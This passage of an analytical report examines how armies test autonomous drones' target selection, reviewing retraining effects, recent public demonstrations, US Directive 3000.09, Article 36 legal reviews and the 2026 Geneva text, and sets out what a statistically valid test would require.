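Developers can respond to these changes by collecting images from the war, retraining the software and sending it back to the front. Retraining is a good response when the problem is the scene, because the scene won't change in reaction to the new software. If the training images included no snow, for example, adding snowy ones will probably help. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images that resemble the setting where a system will be used is "still crucial".

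Retraining can improve one result and worsen another. Liezenga and colleagues further trained their programs on civilian drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. One program's average precision on aerial military footage rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but its average precision on ground footage fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. An army that checked only the aerial result would have missed this decline.

Stein and colleagues tried to improve the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles by adding artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs. The score rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering less than half of the drop caused by camouflage. Training on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles might have worked better, but the researchers used such photographs only to adapt the image-editing program that added the artificial camouflage. When pictures from the adapted program made up half of the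 training images instead of a quarter, the score for the special covering rose to 79.8, but the score for all camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9.

Retraining on incomplete field data may even make the software worse at recognising whatever the data leave out. In one of Shaya's experiments, the program had training images from a new angle for most types of vehicle but not for a few. It identified those few correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no training images from that angle, and it mostly mistook them for types for which it did have such images. An army at war will collect many images of enemy carriers and probably far fewer of local farm trucks. If the same effect occurred, retraining could make the software more likely to mistake a farm truck for a carrier.

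Field data also lack the ground truth available on a test range, so somebody has to label each image, often without knowing what the object was. The images may be biased as well, because a drone that records only what it detects brings back no examples of the carriers it missed. Matviyuk says automatic targeting finds fewer than half of its targets. If so, developers will mostly be retraining it on targets that were poorly hidden.

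When an enemy adapts, the software's performance depends on how quickly developers can update it compared with how often the enemy changes its habits. Suppose the software selects 90% of targets when its training is up to date and 50% after the enemy changes its habits, and that developers need 20 days to collect images, label them and retrain it. If the enemy changes every 60 days, the software is out of date a third of the time and selects about 77% of targets on average. If the enemy changes every 20 days, each update is out of date by the time it is ready, so the software keeps selecting only 50%.

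These numbers are invented, but they show why a commander might skip testing. Each retrained version needs its own clean trials, and if a proper test takes another 20 days, the average in the first case falls to about 63%. Skipping the test keeps the calculated average higher, but then nobody has measured the new software's rate of wrongful selection.

Adapting to the weapon also hinders the enemy. A soldier who has to somersault for 300 metres arrives slowly and tired, and a carrier that stays under a net can't transport troops. A weapon might therefore be useful even while it misses most of its targets, because it forces the enemy to hide. This is a serious argument for retraining quickly and accepting an imperfect result, at least when the errors are missed targets.

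Retraining the software on field images does not protect a farmer who drives a pickup. If soldiers respond to the drones by travelling in civilian pickups, the next batch of images will contain many pickups correctly labelled as targets. Retraining on them may teach the software to select pickups. Its recall would rise, and the developers could report that it had adapted to the enemy's new tactics. Only a new test with ordinary pickups among the non-targets would show how many farmers' trucks it now selects as well.

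## What have recent public tests shown?

Recent public tests have shown that drones and ground robots can find a vehicle on a range, travel to it and attack it with little human help. But no published account of the tests below shows how often the system selected the wrong object or describes a non-target that it had to leave alone. In two of the tests, a person made the final choice.

| Event | Who ran it | What the system chose among | Number of runs | Were non-targets present? | Did a person approve the attack? | Who checked the result? |
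|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, January 2026 | BAE Systems Bofors, with Scaleout's software | Several objects, one of them an engineering vehicle | One described, total not reported | Not reported | No, but people set the mission and a pilot stood by | Not reported |
| Central California, shown February 2026 | Scout AI | One truck, other objects not reported | One described, total not reported | Not reported | A commander approved the plan, but reportedly nobody approved the strike itself | The system assessed its own strike, outside check not reported |
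| Camp Blanding, Florida, January 2026 | US military, with Auterion and other companies | A column of inflatable tanks | One described, total not reported | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Fort Knox, Kentucky, October 2026 | DARPA | One target described, other objects not reported | One described, total not reported | Not reported | Yes | One of the robots looked at the target, outside check not reported |
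| Near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, 2024 | Not reported (the account comes from a drone maker) | Whatever was in an area | One, with ten drones | Not reported | Apparently not | Somebody inferred it from a later flight |

### The Swedish drone's order of priority

The Swedish trial comes closest to a test of autonomous target selection. A small drone searched a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms manufacturer, is developing the drone as a cheap loitering munition, and the start-up Scaleout supplied the software. A person started the mission by pressing a button, and a pilot with a working radio link stood by but did not intervene. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole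 flight less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

Software needs an order of priority to rank objects by value, and people supplied at least part of it. Tom's Hardware reports that people set the mission's parameters, which were to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. If the parameters named a type of vehicle and the drone had to pick out an example, this still counts as autonomous target selection under the Pentagon's definition, although people would have decided that this type mattered most.

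The accounts do not identify the other objects. If they were all enemy vehicles, the drone could have chosen a less suitable target but not a wrongful one. If one was a snowplough, the drone had only one chance to choose it wrongly. Software choosing at random among the four objects would have picked the engineering vehicle a quarter of the time. One trial without an error rules out only an error rate above 95%.

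BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike. According to TechRadar, the release covers a three-day gathering of about 20 start-ups and technology companies in Karlskoga. The omission is no reason to doubt that the strike happened, but it leaves the software's supplier as the main source on what the software did.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), published by the supplier, Scaleout, describes in more detail what seems to be a separate flight at Karlskoga, with a different aircraft. The trial took place at −18°C, over snow and in heavy fog, with three types of target: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. (The company places the flight "deep in the Swedish arctic", although Karlskoga is roughly 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.) Fog and snow were good test conditions because developers may not have covered them in training. The company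 writes that the fog "challenged our object detection models", but does not say how many vehicles the software missed or mislabelled.

It does report that the software estimated a target's position to within one to two metres, so somebody must have known where the vehicles stood. With a record of those positions and the drone's log, the company could have counted how often the software chose the right vehicle, at least among those three types. Either nobody made that count or the company did not publish it.

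Scaleout also says that the software updates its ranking throughout the flight and can switch to a new target without human approval. The software may therefore have ranked the wrong vehicle first for part of a flight that ended at the right one. Testers would need to log the ranking continuously and decide beforehand when a ranking counts as a selection.

Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, said that a model trained in a desert "will not work well" in a city, in an interview published in Italian in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. He proposes releasing several new versions during a day or an operation, each trained on data from the field. This might help the drone recognise an unfamiliar vehicle later the same day, but testers could not properly check each new version at that pace.

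### One truck in California

In February 2026, Scout AI, a Californian start-up, showed a video of a mission in which its software destroyed a truck. The software turned a command into a plan for a ground vehicle and several drones. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which hit the truck and detonated the explosive it carried, according to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*.

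Jacobs writes that the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention". Scout AI (2026) describes a larger human role in its press release, saying that the commander approved the plan before the software carried it out and that a human operator remained in the loop "for supervision". Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan and then watched without stepping in.

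Whether a person or the software selected the target depends on whether the plan named a particular truck or only a type of vehicle to search for. Neither account quotes the command or mentions a second vehicle. If the truck was the only vehicle there, the software had to find it but didn't have to choose it from among others.

The company says it filmed the mission without scripted control, computer-generated images or manual operation. That addresses the suspicion that the video was faked, but the flight could still have succeeded by luck.

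The system also assessed the damage from its own strike. A quick damage report is useful to a commander, but it is weak evidence that the system selected the right target, because software that misidentified a farm truck as the target may then report that it destroyed the target.

Testers can also vary the wording of orders given in ordinary language. A commander might ask for "the truck by the trees" one day and "the vehicle at the edge of the wood" the next, and the software might search for different things. Jacobs reports that Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, said it is difficult to verify that models of this kind behave reliably. Scout AI expects the system to need at least another year of development before it is ready for deployment.

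### When a person makes the choice

In January 2026, troops at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida, launched four small drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three, and the targets exploded almost together, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). The strikes were part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for trying out ways of fighting with and against AI. A defence official did not specify if or how the drones had used AI when DefenseScoop asked.

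According to an account in Defense and Munitions from Auterion, which supplied the software that coordinated the drones, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software navigated, kept the drones apart and steered them to their targets. So a person apparently selected the tanks. The event is evidence that one operator can attack three targets at nearly the same time, which is new and militarily important, but it provides almost no evidence about whether software can tell a tank from a tractor.

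DefenseScoop dates the test to 8 January and counts four drones, some carrying explosives, while Auterion gives 13 January and counts three, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Auterion may not have counted the leading drone, or there may have been two events. The company calls the setting "contested" and "operationally realistic", but the accounts don't describe any jamming or anyone defending the tanks.

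The Pentagon planned a second event there for 22–26 June and chose 25 companies, including Auterion and Scout AI, from 133 submissions, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). Some companies were to demonstrate their systems and others to observe. The event would be a good opportunity to run many systems through the same scenes and count each one's errors. Jamison, writing before the event, does not mention a plan to do so.

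At Fort Knox, DARPA gave the software a larger part in the search, but a person decided whether to attack. After a simulated tip from satellite images, an operator sent four driverless ground vehicles, three of them carrying a drone, to look for the enemy. The lead vehicle detected a possible target partway up a hill and stopped to wait for orders. Two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards (275 metres) away. "They don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," said Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

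OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays a US Army article, reports that the operator receives each detection as a cropped image from the robot. An operator who sees a tractor in the image can refuse to attack. But the crop may leave out someone standing a few metres from an enemy carrier, and if the software fails to detect a person, the operator gets no image of him.

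The operator can also make mistakes. In the earlier crowded scene, software with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate picks out an average of 9.5 targets and 20 non-targets. If an operator reviews all of these and approves every real target but also, by mistake, one non-target in ten, two wrongful attacks remain on average, and precision rises from 32% to 83%. This improvement depends on the operator's error rate, which could be much higher late at night with four robots sending images at once. Testers have to score the operator and the software together, under a realistic workload, to learn their combined error rate.

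The Fort Knox accounts do not give the number of images the operator saw or rejected. The test was also the team's first attempt at the whole sequence, from satellite image to robots on the ground, and such an attempt can succeed without measuring how well any one part works. RACER, the programme behind the test, is mainly about driving, and DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) presents off-road autonomy as the programme's main achievement.

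DARPA plans another test in December with serving soldiers. It could come closer to an operational test than the October event did if ordinary soldiers operate the system and testers record what those soldiers decide.

### Why four successes are weak evidence

All four range events ended with a hit. Companies and armed forces publicise their successes, so this would probably have been true even if the systems often failed. If a drone succeeds on half its flights, a company that films five independent attempts has a 97% chance of recording at least one success. Viewers who see only that video cannot tell this drone from one that succeeds every time.

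This doesn't mean that the companies hid failures. They may have flown once and succeeded.

The US Army has been working on target-recognition software and planned to test it in flight at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The test could provide better evidence, though no result appears to be public. The Army has an interest in success too, but as the future user it would benefit from learning about failures early. A published result would be most useful if it gave separate counts for targets and non-targets.

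### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that a trial against real enemies took place in 2024. In his account, made public in June 2026, ten drones flew into an area near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine that Russian forces were trying to capture, and attacked whatever they found there. There was no video of the attacks, and the result was inferred from a later flight over the area.

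A later flight can't establish what caused the wrecks and bodies it films. Artillery and other drones were hitting the same front, so the ten drones may not have caused a truck fire. Survivors may have moved the wounded and towed away damaged vehicles. If a drone attacked a patch of warm ground and hit nothing else, it may have left no visible trace.

Scoring a drone's selection also requires knowing what else it could have chosen. A wreck shows at most one object that a drone attacked, not the soldier it failed to detect or the villager it detected and ignored. Without counting such people, nobody can calculate recall or a false-positive rate. Even calculating precision requires matching each drone to what it attacked and establishing what that was.

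The mix of people and vehicles causes another difficulty. Most residents had left Chasiv Yar by then, although some remained. Suppose that 95% of the people and vehicles in the area were Russian military. Ten drones choosing completely at random would then have about a 60% chance of attacking only military targets. A perfect result would be nearly as consistent with no discrimination at all as with excellent software. (Even ten correct choices with full records would rule out only an error rate above 26%.)

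The phrase "whatever they found" also leaves unclear whether the software had to distinguish civilians from legitimate targets. If the drones were supposed to attack any person or vehicle in the area, people had already made the important judgement by assuming that nobody there was a civilian. A drone that attacked a villager under such an order would have worked as intended.

Kokhanovskyy makes drones and may benefit if customers believe that his weapons can work alone, but if he had invented the story, he might have claimed better proof than a later flight. His claim is plausible given what small drones have since done on test ranges, but he is the only source for it. It is some evidence that the attack took place and very little evidence that the drones selected the right targets.

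### Can an army test a weapon in combat?

Combat involves real vehicles, unplanned smoke and traffic, and an enemy trying hard to survive, conditions that no test range can reproduce. The Ukrainian company Aero Center, for example, learned at the front how often camouflage defeats automatic targeting. An army under attack may also be unable to wait months for a thorough range test.

Ukrainian companies train small AI models on small datasets instead of building large, all-purpose ones, and sell the software in modules that fit many kinds of drone, according to a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Small models presumably take less time to correct when soldiers report a fault. But the modules can go into small attack drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. A turret's camera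 films a truck from the side and a drone's camera films it from above, so a module's good record on one is weak evidence of how it will perform on the other.

The US Army War College article *Constraint Breeds Lethality* argues that wartime constraints lead adversaries to build more lethal weapons than well-funded Western procurement does. It draws on strikes by the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, of which public trackers had documented about 2,800 by mid-2024. The Pentagon's Project Agincourt will also use combat performance to help decide which systems to expand. A large number of documented strikes is meaningful evidence of lethality, but a count of strikes, like a hit rate, omits the targets that the weapon never attacked. An operator also normally chooses the Lancet's target, so most of those strikes are not evidence of how well software selects targets.

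Documented strikes are also an unrepresentative sample. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that left a record is an error called survivorship bias. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones that choose their own targets. Sixty keep their radio link and send back video, and 57 of those (95%) choose correctly. The other 40 fly into jamming and smoke and lose the link, and only 24 of those (60%) choose correctly. The developers see a 95% success rate, but the true rate is 81%.

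Armies want autonomous target selection mainly for places where the radio link fails, which are also the places that yield the fewest recordings. A drone could store its log on board, but the explosion from a successful attack may destroy it.

Investigators can sometimes recover a log from the wreckage. *Blitzkrieg*, a blog post by elmerdata, relays a New York Times report that Russia tested self-targeting drones over the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. Operators had directed one drone towards the area of a petrol station, and Ukrainian investigators, who found damaged but readable computer hardware in the wreckage, concluded that it then selected the specific target itself. The strike was fatal. This account is second-hand, and Ukraine is a party to the war, but a recovered computer could be much better evidence of how a drone chose its target than a view of the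 damage from above.

The case also shows that when an army uses combat as a test, it endangers people who, unlike role players on a range, haven't agreed to take part and don't know that there is a test, such as those at a petrol station. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat and has continued to develop its use despite civilian casualties. If the software wrongly selects a target on a range, the developers lose a pickup and can correct the fault before the next flight, but in a city they may learn about it only after it has killed someone, if at all.

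Defenders of combat testing can reply that if an army would otherwise shell the village, a drone that selects targets badly could still do less harm to civilians. That may be true in a particular battle, but checking it requires the drone's rate of wrongful selection, which combat records rarely provide. The comparison also changes if cheap autonomous drones lead the army to attack places it would otherwise have left alone.

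An army can get some of the benefits without letting the software attack. It could install the software on drones that people fly, have it record what it would have selected, and leave every decision to the pilot. This would expose the software to real camouflage and traffic without adding to the danger for people on the ground. Analysts could then examine each case where the pilot and the software disagreed, and developers would see when their software would have attacked a farm truck, for example. Pilots make mistakes too, so their choices aren't ground truth, and the recordings would still stop when the link failed.

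## What testing do military policy and the law of war require?

US military policy requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including tests against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after changes, but it sets no error rate or number of trials. The law of war obliges most states to review the legality of new weapons but prescribes no particular tests. The text on autonomous weapons that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 is not binding. An army could therefore claim to have met every written requirement without testing its drone on a pickup covered by a tarpaulin.

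### The testing duties in Directive 3000.09

The American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy that also supplies the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Its testing section applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so a drone bought quickly must meet the same testing requirements as a bomb developed over ten years.

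Engineers have to carry out verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. The grassland drone that mistakes tarpaulins for armour could pass verification but should fail validation.

The weapon must also go through developmental and operational tests that give "sufficient confidence" that it will work in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A driver who follows a script doesn't adapt, so the drivers and role players need a reason to beat the drone, as the Marines with the cardboard box had. The testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and the tests should show that the drone completes its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, the drone has to break off or ask the operator.

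For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data. Rapid reprogramming is useful against an enemy who changes his habits every few weeks, but the requirement covers only speed, so software that quickly learned to attack civilian pickups would meet it.

After the first operational test, any change must go through "appropriate" checks to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The department is most specific about changes to a weapon's operating states, which might include searching, following a target and attacking. A new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the drone moves between states may require a new operational test. For example, an update might let the drone go back to searching when its target disappears behind the barn, and then choose another vehicle.

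How the policy applies to retraining is less clear. New training images can change which vehicles the drone selects without changing any of its operating states. The general rule on changes still applies, but the department doesn't specify whether a low rate of wrongful selection counts as a critical safety feature.

Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. For the first approval, the officials must verify that there is a test plan and that the design "accounts for risks to non-targets". For the second, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved.

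Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, such as operator-supervised ones that defend a staffed base by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't remove the testing duties, but without the review, the three officials don't have to check that anyone carried them out.

### What the directive leaves open

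The directive describes how much testing is enough with words like "sufficient", "realistic" and "appropriate". It sets no maximum error rate, sample size or level of confidence, and has no rule about the share of non-targets in a test scene. Two officials could therefore cite the same clause when one might be satisfied with twelve clean flights over a field with two carriers and nothing else, and the other might want thousands of clean encounters with non-targets.

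Some of this vagueness is defensible. The department wants the standard to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and a gun that shoots at missiles over the open sea doesn't need the same limit as a drone over a village. The department also leaves the numbers to particular offices. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and the operational test office, DOT&E, oversees standards for realistic tests and data collection. But an outsider who hears that a weapon complies with the directive learns only that the officials were satisfied, not what thresholds they applied.

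In 2012, the tests had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended. The current wording requires only that they "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Paul Scharre calls a softer requirement in CNAS (2023). It is also more realistic, since no number of trials can guarantee this. But the new wording has little force unless someone states what failure rate is low enough and with what confidence the tests must show it.

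Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies for testing and use, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive. No new text appears to be public yet, so outsiders can compare a test only with the 2023 version. An update could make testing stricter or looser. The clause on retesting after changes would be worth checking first, because developers now want to retrain software often.

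### What a lawyer has to ask about a new weapon

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state runs its own review and need not publish it. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews, including when the department modifies an autonomous weapon.

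To review a rifle, the reviewer mostly needs to study the rifle and its ammunition. Some weapons are unlawful by nature because they cause unnecessary suffering or because nobody can aim them at a particular target. An ordinary rifle has neither problem, and the soldier who fires it has to tell fighters from civilians. When software selects the target, the software does part of that job, and the reviewer needs test data as well as a description of the hardware to assess how well it does so.

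| Rule in the law of war | What test data can help to show | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only combatants and military objects, and not civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) | How often the software selects civilians and civilian objects | How low that rate must be |
| Doubt: presume that a person is a civilian | Whether the software selects nobody when the picture is unclear | How much doubt is too much |
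| Proportionality: don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Whether the software detects people near the target | Whether the military gain justifies the risk to them |
| Precautions: call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected | Whether the software stops when the scene changes late in the attack | How much checking is feasible in battle |

The law doesn't set a maximum false-positive rate for the first row. A single number would be hard to defend, because the same rate produces far more wrongful selections where non-targets are common. A reviewer might reasonably approve a drone for an empty strip of desert and forbid it in a town. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows this, provided that the test report breaks errors down by type of object and setting.

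Ordinary test scores also don't use the law's categories. If the grassland drone, sent to attack carriers, selects a role player in uniform, the testers record a wrongful selection, but a real soldier in his place could be a lawful target. A surrendering soldier or an army medic is protected, though neither is a civilian. A lawyer who receives only the total number of wrongful selections can't tell what kinds of mistakes the drone made, so the ground truth has to include the legal status that each person or object represents.

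Even good data leave a gap in the last row, because testers never watch an armed drone complete its approach to a living person.

### Are the existing reviews enough?

At a meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for more restrictions or bans. He said states should decide for themselves how to keep such weapons under human control, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey also opposes a binding treaty. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate insisted that each state conduct legal reviews under its own obligations, and that nothing in the Geneva text should require anyone to share source code or training data.

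A reasonable legal argument supports this position. Article 36 applies to every new weapon, whatever the technology, and a reviewer can already attach conditions to an approval or refuse it for lack of evidence. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico said that states need legal reviews to identify in advance the conditions that would make the use of such weapons lawful. That is close to asking for an operating envelope, which states can do without a new treaty.

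The opposing argument is that a review covers one weapon at one time, but the behaviour of trained software changes with its surroundings and with each update. In the radar experiment with civilian vehicles, a program was nearly always right in the scenes where it had trained but usually wrong in new places. A reviewer who had seen only the good result could not have found the problem by reading the law, however carefully.

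An army may also update its targeting software faster than lawyers can review it. The head of the Swedish start-up Scaleout proposes releasing several new versions within a day. If an army released three a day and a legal review took ten days, about 30 newer versions would be out by the time each review ended. The army could instead review the retraining process once and approve every version it produces, but its lawyers would then rely on someone else to notice when a version goes wrong.

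At the September meeting, Austria, which wants a binding treaty, warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. For example, two states could test the same drone on different ranges, reach opposite conclusions and keep both reviews secret. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people.

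Supporters of the existing system seem right that the legal question can be answered without a new principle. However, they haven't shown that reviewers will usually receive the data they need to answer it, and Article 36 doesn't require anyone to collect that data in a particular way. States could review this kind of software adequately if they limited each approval to tested conditions and repeated the tests after retraining. Existing law allows this but doesn't explicitly require it.

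### The Geneva text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted a set of "elements" for a possible future agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding.

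The previous December's draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has a clause on testing. It says that states should ensure that the right people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, partly by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The clause gives no error rates or sample sizes and doesn't mention an enemy who adapts. A state that had run only simulations might claim to have complied.

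The draft is in one way clearer than the American directive about changes to a weapon. It says states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Retraining that made a drone select more pickups would fall under that wording, whether or not anyone called the drone's restraint a safety feature. The draft also says states should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention, including by learning during an operation.

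Delegates weakened the text in the final week. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four terms don't appear in the December draft, so delegates seem to have added them in 2026 and then removed them. Tests of target selection mainly measure predictability and reliability, and traceability would help investigators find out why a weapon selected a particular target.

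The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the September meeting that the final text lists measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. He said these measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. His summary doesn't mention testing by name, but a state can hardly meet that requirement without some testing. The wording on legal reviews may also have become firmer. The December draft used "should" in the paragraph on reviews, and Turkey listed that paragraph among those that now use "must", but it stated for the record that these paragraphs create no new obligations.

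The experts asked the treaty's November review conference to endorse their text and decide what to do next. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them members of the treaty. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of experts now has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Neither article mentions a formal endorsement of the September text.

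The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Little has changed for testers. States will probably have no agreed international standard for how often a weapon may select the wrong target until at least 2028, and the experts might not propose one even then.

### The pressure for speed

The Pentagon is trying to get autonomous weapons to its troops much faster. Project Agincourt is to build a new Autonomous Warfare Command that can begin work by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders want to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the leaders issued a memo on 30 November with dates for consulting Congress, creating careers in robotics and nominating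 a commander. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, though that may mean little because the memo is one page long and is about setting up a headquarters.

The directive's testing requirements still apply to whatever the project buys. But if a drone wins a competition in the spring and troops want it by the autumn, its testers will have only a few months to find its errors. There will also be pressure to count the win as part of the test, even though the competition may not have included any non-targets.

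The department has gone further for weapons against drones. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told lawyers to complete their reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the required information, ExecutiveGov reports. The limit doesn't cover other autonomous weapons, and it doesn't directly shorten testing, because the ten days start only when the information arrives. But it discourages lawyers from asking for more trials when, for example, the file includes no flights near civilian aircraft.

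The memo's rules on sharing results may matter more for target selection. Officials must use existing test results and approvals from other parts of the government to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. But the same threat can appear among different non-targets. A gun trained to pick out small drones above an empty desert may have to distinguish them from geese, hobby aircraft and rescue helicopters at a base beside a lake. Whether that counts as a material change will depend on who decides. Many of these guns are also exempt from the directive's senior review because they defend staffed bases under an operator's supervision.

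In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff of DOT&E, the independent office that might notice such problems, cut by about half, to 46 people, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant or not required by law. The services run most of the tests, so the cut doesn't directly reduce the number of flights. However, under the directive DOT&E approves operational test plans for the programmes it oversees, judges whether the tests were realistic enough, and directs which data the services collect after a weapon enters service. It now has to do this with fewer people, just as developers want to update software more often. If it oversees fewer programmes as a result, the services that want the weapons will make more of these judgements themselves.

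Officials defend speed by arguing that delay also leads to deaths. In his memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. Suppose that enemy drones kill two people a month at a base and a new gun would prevent those deaths. Two more months of testing would then result in four deaths, which testers need to count when weighing the risks.

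Critics can answer that a fault in the weapon can also cause deaths, and that nobody knows how many until somebody has tested it. If there is a 10% chance that the gun has a fault that would kill 60 people before anyone corrected it, fielding it untested would cause six deaths on average. That is worse than waiting, if the test would find the fault. If the chance is 5%, the average is three deaths, and waiting is worse. (These figures are invented, and a real comparison would also have to consider whose lives are at risk.) The case for speed is therefore strongest when earlier tests have shown that a serious fault is unlikely.

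As a compromise, the memo allows interim approvals, which let troops use a weapon for a limited time or under certain conditions if testing "points to low or manageable risk". This could save lives at the base while the trials continue, but a short test can understate the risk by chance.

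## What would a valid test of target selection consist of?

A valid test starts with a written claim about how often the weapon selects the wrong object, and in what conditions. Testers then try to disprove the claim in every fair way. They draw scenes from those conditions and fill them with vehicles and people the developer has never seen. An opposing team tries to cause mistakes, and someone other than the developer scores the results under rules fixed beforehand. Showing that the imagined drone makes fewer than one wrongful selection in 100 encounters would take about 57 different scenes, or roughly six weeks of flying at two scenes a day.

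### A claim that the drone could fail

The claim might be that, over open farmland in dry daylight from May to September, the drone selects fewer than 1 in 100 of the non-targets it encounters and at least 80% of the armoured carriers. An annex would list the models of carrier, the kinds of non-target, the drone's height and what the enemy may do. The maker could call almost any result a success if the claim had no error limit. The operating envelope is needed to judge whether a scene in a snowstorm is a fair test. The 80% minimum is included because a drone that never attacked anything would otherwise pass.

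The same error rate does more harm in heavy traffic, so an army should first decide how much harm it could justify and then use that to set the limit on the error rate.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's core rules for buying software and finds them less specific about performance that varies by chance, the limits of the operating envelope and testing under changed conditions. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office fills some of the gap.

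### Drawing the scenes

Testers should draw the scenes at random from the envelope. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense lists what can vary, from sun angle and visibility to vegetation, wildlife, bystanders and the enemy's actions, and estimates that the combinations could easily number billions or trillions. Ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion. Nobody can test them all, but a random sample supports a claim about the average over the envelope, however many combinations there are, just as a poll of randomly chosen voters supports a claim about the whole electorate.

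If testers pick the scenes themselves, they have no theory to predict what the software will do in scenes that fall between the ones they tested, and the Department of Defense warns that such software often reacts chaotically to small changes in its input. A drone that ignores a pickup from 200 metres and from 400 metres might still select it from 300.

Random sampling tends to miss rare conditions. A condition that makes up 1% of the envelope has a 56% chance of appearing in none of the 57 scenes. Testers should add scenes for rare cases in which an error could do great harm, such as an ambulance on the track, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the average.

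The vehicles, people and places should be new to the developer, because otherwise the software may only be recognizing them from its training. The test should also include many of each. If all 57 scenes use the same 12 pickups, the test has sampled only 12 pickups, however many encounters it includes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test dataset and tells testers to withhold it from the developer with the help of a "trusted agent". On a range, the agent could hire local cars and keep the developer's engineers away until the flights begin.

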